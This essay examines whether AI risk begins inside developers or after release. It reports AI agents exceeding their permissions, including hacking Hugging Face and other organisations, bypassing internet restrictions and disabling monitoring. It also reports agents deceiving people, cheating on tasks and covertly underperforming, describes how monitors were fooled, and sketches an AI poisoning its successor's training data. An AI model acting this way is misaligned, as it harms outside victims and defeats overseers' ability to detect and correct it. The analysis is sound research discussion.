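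METR had also planned to verify how much computing power Anthropic devotes to safety, but Pistillo and colleagues report that this check was dropped partway through the project. Anthropic's own figure, which nobody independent has confirmed, is about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally.

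METR was able to compare Anthropic's August Risk Report with the private version and with other internal data. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". So the employees' estimates were probably far too high, and the company's official account was too low. A reader can't correct for both errors by discounting everything a company says by the same amount.

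Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2022 scenario about Magma and Alex, now works at METR. After reading the report, she thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company had said only that it might cross it soon.

### Could an AI have run without permission?

Faster research shows that AI has become important inside a company, but not whether the AI could do anything the company wouldn't want. METR had studied that question earlier in the year in its first Frontier Risk Report, a joint report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that covered February and March 2026 and came out in May. The four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and private information about how they used them.

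METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, which METR defines as a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". But they couldn't have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept one going while the company seriously tried to shut it down.

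Like Delaney and colleagues, METR considered means, motive and opportunity separately.

To assess whether agents had the means for a rogue deployment, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. It found that agents were already doing significant engineering work. They could finish projects that would take an expert days or weeks when progress was easy to check, as in finding software vulnerabilities or rebuilding an existing program. They were much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, which are the skills that a large, lasting rogue deployment would need most.

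To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, the companies' private reports and its own tests. It charted each incident by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how much it had done to avoid detection. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or went beyond what they were allowed to do, sometimes egregiously, to finish the task or appear to. Agents had cheated on some of the long tasks they seemed to have completed. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

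Evidence that AIs cheat on tests leaves a gap in the case for takeover. An AI that cheats to pass a test usually has no further use for the deception once it has passed, while scheming requires an aim that lasts from one task to the next. Tests for such aims aren't very reliable. Pistillo and colleagues note that standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from "Hacker-Opus", a model that Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

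The findings on opportunity were mixed. Monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour in practice, but their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. METR researcher David Rein spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring, playing the part of the AI, and succeeded with modest effort. He had an advantage an AI would lack, because nobody was reading his notes. METR thought the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also seen his planning.

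An AI's planning is visible because the best models still reason in ordinary language when a task is hard. METR, which had information about how the companies built their models, concluded that each company's most capable model couldn't carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The switch away from readable reasoning that *AI 2027* assumes for 2027 had therefore not happened by March 2026. The models' reliance on written reasoning is also the main reason to think that evading the monitors would have been very hard for them.

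METR expected any rogue deployment to be small because the agents were bad at stealth and strategy, people could read their reasoning, and a company that noticed signs of one could find and stop it. None of these conditions is permanent, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

By October there was a case that looks a little like a rogue deployment. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and OpenAI published an account of it among its misalignment reports. These deployments may meet Redwood's definition of a rogue deployment. But an agent might switch off a monitor just because the monitor was slowing down a job, and turning off one safeguard is different from removing all of them.

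### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented of the year's incidents. OpenAI was testing how good its models are at hacking. METR's "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration" (August 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

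The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026). For nine days after the attack began, OpenAI did not learn from its oversight what 700 of its own agents were doing.

Nine days is a long time, but this doesn't contradict METR's finding in May that agents couldn't hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been looking for one, and the company moved to contain the agents once it knew what they were doing. It also isn't clear that they were a rogue deployment, since OpenAI had started them and knew they were running, even though it didn't know what they were doing.

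At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during evaluations it had set up incorrectly, the earliest of them in April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally, according to Anadolu Agency's "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests" (July 2026). Mythos 5 also produced a malicious package on PyPI, a public library from which programmers download software, and the package ran on 15 systems.

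One of the models in this case, Opus 4.7, may already have been released when it broke out of a test, since Anthropic published its system card in April. A badly configured test environment allowed the harm, and a released model can escape from such an environment as easily as an unreleased one.

In another incident at OpenAI in September, during training, an agent got around a restriction on its internet access and asked questions of a chatbot outside the company. According to OpenAI's timings, quoted by Pistillo and colleagues, the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. This was a great improvement on July, but the agent could still keep working for most of those three hours, which is long enough for an agent to do a lot.

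Pistillo and colleagues also list an OpenAI agent that, in the BBC's words, "infiltrated" an Australian government website, as well as intrusions into other companies by models from Google and Meta. They don't describe these cases or say how each began.

| Incident | Developer | Stage | Who or what it affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Testing | Hugging Face's systems |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic | Testing | The three organisations; a malicious package ran on 15 systems |
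| Outside chatbot, September | OpenAI | Training | A chatbot run by somebody else |
| Monitoring disabled, reported in October | OpenAI | Apparently internal use | OpenAI's own safeguards |
| Australian government website | OpenAI | Not specified by Pistillo and colleagues | A government website |

### Did these begin in internal deployment?

Pistillo and colleagues say all the incidents originated in internal deployment. That is hard to reconcile with the definition Apollo published in 2025, in which Stix and colleagues used the term to mean making a system available for access or use only by its developer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was measuring what its agents could do rather than using them for work. The September agent was still in training, so it was even further from being a finished system that someone had decided to use.

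A broad reading of Apollo's wording would cover these tests, as it would Larch's hacking exercise. But applied consistently, that reading would count nearly every model as internally deployed from the first time a researcher ran it, and the term would no longer distinguish internal deployment from training and testing. Anthropic keeps these categories separate. In October it published a further account of such cases, "Investigating Unintended Model Actions in Our Evaluations and Internal Use".

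These dangers are better described as beginning before or apart from release, and the clearest ones began in tests. This supports METR's January 2025 argument, which included danger during training, more directly than Apollo's argument about AI systems with privileged jobs. None of the harm to outsiders in the first three cases depended on an AI having staff permissions or editing its successor's code.

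The distinction affects what a company should do. Apollo's recommended rules on which people and systems may use an internal model, and for what, would have done little to protect Hugging Face, because a hacking test is designed to encourage a model to hack. The isolation around the test failed. The laws have a similar weakness. California requires a review only before "extensive" internal use, and an evaluation lasting a few days might come well before that.

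There is less public evidence for the danger that most concerned Apollo, the sabotage of AI research. OpenAI has published a report, last updated on 4 November 2026, on covert underperformance on safety research tasks. Pistillo and colleagues cite it when discussing attempts to sabotage research or evaluations. Such underperformance resembles the behaviour that exposes Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. But a model could also underperform because it dislikes a task or wants to finish quickly, and nobody has shown that such a model had a plan for its successor.

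### What did the companies stop?

OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face intrusion in part by pausing some of its training, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The pause lasted two weeks and applied to the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for deployment, according to Axios's "OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face" (August 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and receives a reward for doing well. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

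Anthropic wrote in "Improving our alignment and security efforts" (August 2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI went further after the September incident, saying it would pause the remaining training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's "OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs" (September 2026).

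A model without tools can answer a question but can't run a program or open a web page, so the last measure would stop most of what an agent does for a company and come close to pausing internal deployment. These decisions are themselves evidence. Pausing is expensive and OpenAI had competitors who might not wait, so the managers evidently believed that some models were too dangerous to keep training or using as before, even with no customer involved.

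OpenAI also began publishing regular reports on unauthorised behaviour by its models, starting with six in September. These reports alone should increase the number of publicly known incidents, whether or not the models are getting worse.

### How much control did people lose?

In earlier work, Apollo divided loss of control into three degrees: deviations, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Pistillo and colleagues define bounded loss of control as events that could significantly affect national security and cause great damage or suffering, but that people can still contain, possibly at great cost. This implies that deviations are less serious and that nobody can contain a strict loss of control.

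Apollo calls the incidents of 2026 the first real-world series of bounded losses of control. That judgement depends heavily on what the incidents could have caused. The harm reported so far consists of an intrusion at a company that hosts AI models, breaches at several other organisations, and a malicious package on 15 systems. This is serious for the victims, who hadn't consented to any of it, but it isn't great damage or suffering on a national scale. Judged by that harm, most of the incidents look more like severe deviations. Apollo's label is easier to defend if we consider what 700 coordinated hacking agents might have done to a hospital network or a power company.

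Either way, people regained control each time. But the incidents establish that an AI still in training or testing can harm people who have never used it and don't know it exists, which was conjecture in 2025. A check just before release would have come too late to prevent this harm.

These incidents don't show an attempt at takeover. METR thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them, rather than to steal the answers. That fits its finding in May that agents overreach to succeed at the task they've been given. Coordination between agents on this scale was new, but as far as anyone has established, they were coordinating to do well on a test.

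This motive isn't entirely reassuring, because Cotra's Alex might seize Magma's computers just to secure a high score. The agents in July attacked an outside company to learn about their scoring, a small and clumsy step in the same direction. Unlike Alex, they couldn't keep what they had taken, and there is no sign that they tried to stop people from scoring or retraining them afterwards.

The known incidents are also a biased sample, because they are the ones somebody caught. If Bostrom was right about the treacherous turn, an AI that wanted power in the long run might behave well for now, and so have a cleaner record than the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The lack of any known takeover attempt is some evidence that today's systems aren't scheming, but it would be stronger evidence if companies could say how often their monitors and reviewers miss bad behavior.

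## Why do some analysts still expect danger to begin after release?

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the July attack mainly to a research model that the company used only internally. Many analysts still expect the most serious danger to come after release, when hospitals, governments and millions of people have the technology. Some think AI gains power only as people adopt it. Others worry that institutions could gradually stop needing people, or that criminals could misuse a model they can download.

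### Does power come from adoption?

In April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027* and Apollo's report, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would be like electricity or the internet, transforming society slowly and staying under human control. Their essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes between inventing a new AI method, building products with it, and the years firms spend learning to use those products. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because factory owners had not yet redesigned their factories around it.

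Safety concerns slow adoption further. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test results partly reflected what doctors already suspected. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow wherever mistakes can do this much harm, often because of regulation.

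Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. In the usual takeover story, AI systems gain power as they become more capable, and people then lose control of them. Many safety researchers try to make powerful systems safe, but Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from becoming powerful, by limiting their permissions, monitoring them and adding circuit breakers that stop them automatically. They therefore see both benefits and risks as coming "primarily from AI deployment rather than from development".

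On this view, even if Larch is brilliant in May, it has no power over a bank until the people there decide to trust it, and they will try it on unimportant work first. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips, people will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone would let it run a factory.

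*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argues that slow adopters hardly matter. Its scenario depends mostly on three early adopters: AI companies, the government and the military. An AI company can put a new model to work at once because it faces little regulation and its staff are unusually good at using AI. If this speeds up research enough, later models might overcome whatever is slowing other adopters, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape.

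The reply seems right about who adopts first. Internal deployment is adoption by a single, very eager firm, so an argument that risk comes from deployment doesn't show that it comes from release. The paperclip example is also less reassuring if the robot is scheming, because it would fetch the paperclips properly and wait. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems as detectors. That may work, but the standard evaluations did not catch Hacker-Opus.

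The remaining disagreement is over how fast AI research can go when AI does much of it. Both sides expect a continuous rise, but AI Futures Project points out that a continuous rise can still be dangerously steep. Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their essays, *At a glance*, includes one from August 2026 called "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research". Kirgis and colleagues described the experiment behind that title in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (July 2026). Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written those papers rejected both results.

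This is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled, since METR thought most of the acceleration came from AI helping people. Two papers are also very little evidence about what the next models will do.

### What did the incidents change?

In September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan published an essay on the year's incidents, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise "during development and evaluation" and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as hacking.

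These analysts now accept that a model can endanger outsiders before release, which removes much of the disagreement about timing. But they still reject the idea that an AI outside its developer's control is a catastrophe in itself. They want people to identify what such an AI might do and defend against that. They consider hacking urgent because agents can do it by themselves.

These analysts believe that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and they want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They would spend additional money on controlling AI systems before aligning them. Redwood Research also specialises in control, so the two camps now agree on much of what should happen inside a company, although Redwood worries much more about scheming.

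Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support their prediction that trouble will grow gradually, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation, was much more alarmed. She wrote, in a passage quoted in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, that the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She warned that future swarms might hide their tracks better and that companies could "paper over these problems", so people might not get another warning this clear in time.

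Analysts agree about what happened in July but disagree about what it predicts. One clumsy attack is consistent with AI failures staying visible as they grow, but also with the next group of agents being better at hiding.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if AI were perfectly obedient. They say economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems need people to function. In the United States, about 60% of economic output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output. A shop sells coffee because people have money to buy it, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work.

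If AI does workers' jobs, money no longer flows mainly to workers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. This can happen without any AI scheming. Firms that insist on human oversight may lose business to firms that don't. People may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which gives employers more need to replace them. Companies that profit from the change can spend some of that money to influence laws and public opinion, so voters may find it hard to stop the change.

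In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but lose their say over what the economy is for. In the more extreme one, AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities in an economy that looks rich. The paper develops a worry Christiano had in 2019 and cites him on how hard it would be to oversee AI labour on this scale.

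On this account the danger begins well after release, because a company's internal AI can replace only that company's staff. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional and caused by many AI systems together. Reducing the danger would then depend mostly on how society adopts AI and whether it meets the needs of people who lose their jobs. Even perfect monitoring of a developer's internal agents would not affect either.

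*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress while people gradually lose power. That assumption matters for where danger begins. If AI systems inside a few developers produce more and more of this progress, those systems will have a chance to shape the models that every other institution later buys.

The developers may also be among the first institutions to go through the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Anthropic's safety reviewers read at most about one in a million agent transcripts. The company reached that point without any AI needing to plan it, because agents produce far more than people can read.

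Both accounts could be true, and the slow danger might make the fast one worse. A country that already relied on AI for its income and administration would find it harder to resist a takeover that started in a laboratory, since switching the AI off would severely disrupt both. Analysts disagree about whether research will stay slow enough for the gradual process to come first. Whether gradual disempowerment counts as a takeover also depends on the definition. It does if AI systems only have to end up controlling the future against people's wishes, but not if a takeover requires an AI that seeks control.

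### More users, more attackers

Analysts who worry most about misuse think the number of users matters more than what happens in the lab. Suppose one person in a million would use a powerful model to attack strangers. A company with 5,000 employees probably has no such person, but a product with 500 million users has about 500 of them. Release gives those people access to the model, even though it doesn't make the model more capable.

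Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers who claim no expertise in AI, takes a similar view. They see little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but note that governments, criminals and others could use these tools to do terrible damage even if the software isn't autonomous.

Openly published weights make the problem harder because a company can't take back a file that people have downloaded, the way it can close a customer's account. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. The economist Kenneth Rogoff, in *The Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (August 2026), argues that once the best AI tools spread beyond a few laboratories, rogue states and terrorists will eventually try to use them to develop biological weapons or dirty bombs.

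Slow adoption offers little protection against attackers because, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter in May 2026, an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change how it works. They think the danger depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders. They also doubt that governments can keep dangerous models out of circulation for long. The main techniques of AI are public and rival states can catch up within months, whereas nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

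They would rather strengthen the defenses of potential targets. When a user asks a model for a persuasive email, the request often doesn't show whether it is for marketing or fraud, but a mail filter can check the email for signs of fraud whoever wrote it. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom they were answering, finds this insufficient. He argues that AI's dangers can surprise even its developers, which may justify stopping a company from selling a model.

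The number of users is an incomplete measure of danger because some users can do more than others. A company's staff may have a newer model than its customers, with fewer refusals and much wider access, so a few dishonest employees could be more dangerous than many customers. Harm can also occur without a malicious user, since the agents' attack on Hugging Face did not require anyone at OpenAI to want it.

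But release can also make misuse harder to detect. Shlegeris wrote in his 2024 post for Redwood Research that if a company promises customers strict privacy, it may be unable to stop attackers from improving a jailbreak step by step. The company has no comparable reason to avoid checking how its own staff use the model.

This disagreement is mostly about priorities. The two dangers are separate, and the same model could work against its developer before release and help someone make a weapon afterwards. But the remedies can conflict. Holding a model back keeps it from criminals but also extends the period in which only the company can examine what the model is doing.

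### Couldn't the company switch it off?

Shlegeris granted that a developer could stop a rogue deployment in its own data centre more reliably than it could stop an escaped model, because it could shut down or even destroy the whole building, though at great expense.

Someone has to notice the problem before anyone can respond. Shlegeris thought an AI that already had access to its own weights might need only about twenty lines of code to start an unmonitored copy. That copy might have just ten chips for an hour, but it could take thousands of steps to look for a way to run for longer. By the time a person checked the logs, the short deployment could be over and the longer one under way.

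The July attack suggests that a company can be slow to notice what its own agents are doing. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to work out that its agents were probably responsible. Investigators found that only a handful of roughly 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and found none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

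Someone must also be willing to act. The Stack's *As a viral post claims OpenAI fostered a secret AI civilization* reports that a team at OpenAI saw agents using the internet without permission a month before the attack, but took no decisive action. A company may hesitate because shutting down a data centre could halt its research and cut off its customers, and because an early warning sign may look like another harmless mistake. OpenAI did pause some of its training once the evidence was clear, and in September it stopped a misbehaving run within about three hours.

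Even if an internal rogue deployment is easier to stop than an escaped model, it can still run long enough to do harm. Analysts disagree about facts that a company could measure. It could start a harmless unauthorised copy of a model without telling the staff on duty, and time how long they took to find it and shut it down.

### What could an AI do from inside one company?

Even an undetected AI on its developer's servers has no army or factories, so it would still have to do most of the work of a takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that financial controls and safety regulations already apply to important decisions. Some takeover plans also need customers from the start. Shlegeris gave the example of a model that slowly manipulates public opinion while many people use it as a companion. Larch can't do that while it is fixing training code.

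However, an AI might be able to gain human allies before its public release. AI Futures Project lists the government and the military among important early adopters, and a developer could give them a model before it sells one to the public. In one ending of *AI 2027*, Agent-5 is advising senior politicians and military leaders about six months before its public release. The developer also has money and enormous computing power, although the AI would have to use them without its managers objecting.

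Another reply, which Shlegeris had mentioned, is that the AI could leave the rest to its successors. Suppose that in August Larch adds a few thousand altered examples to the data that will train the next model. That model passes its tests and goes on sale in the spring. Customers then give it access that Larch never had, to their bank accounts, factories and private correspondence.

For Larch's plan to work, the altered examples would have to get past anyone checking the data, and their effect would have to survive the rest of the training. The new model would also have to end up with aims that suited Larch, but crude tampering might just make the model worse at its job. Researchers have deliberately built "sleeper agents", which are models with hidden behaviours, but there is no public case of an AI planting such a behaviour in its successor as part of its own plan.

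If Larch did succeed, people could still disagree about when the danger began. Some might say August, when Larch changed the data and the company lost its best chance to prevent the disaster, while others might say the spring, when customers gave the new model access and an AI could first do great harm. They would agree on the events and disagree only about what "began" means. In August, the company could have prevented the disaster by checking who or what had written its training data. By the spring, much would depend on what each customer allowed the new model to do.
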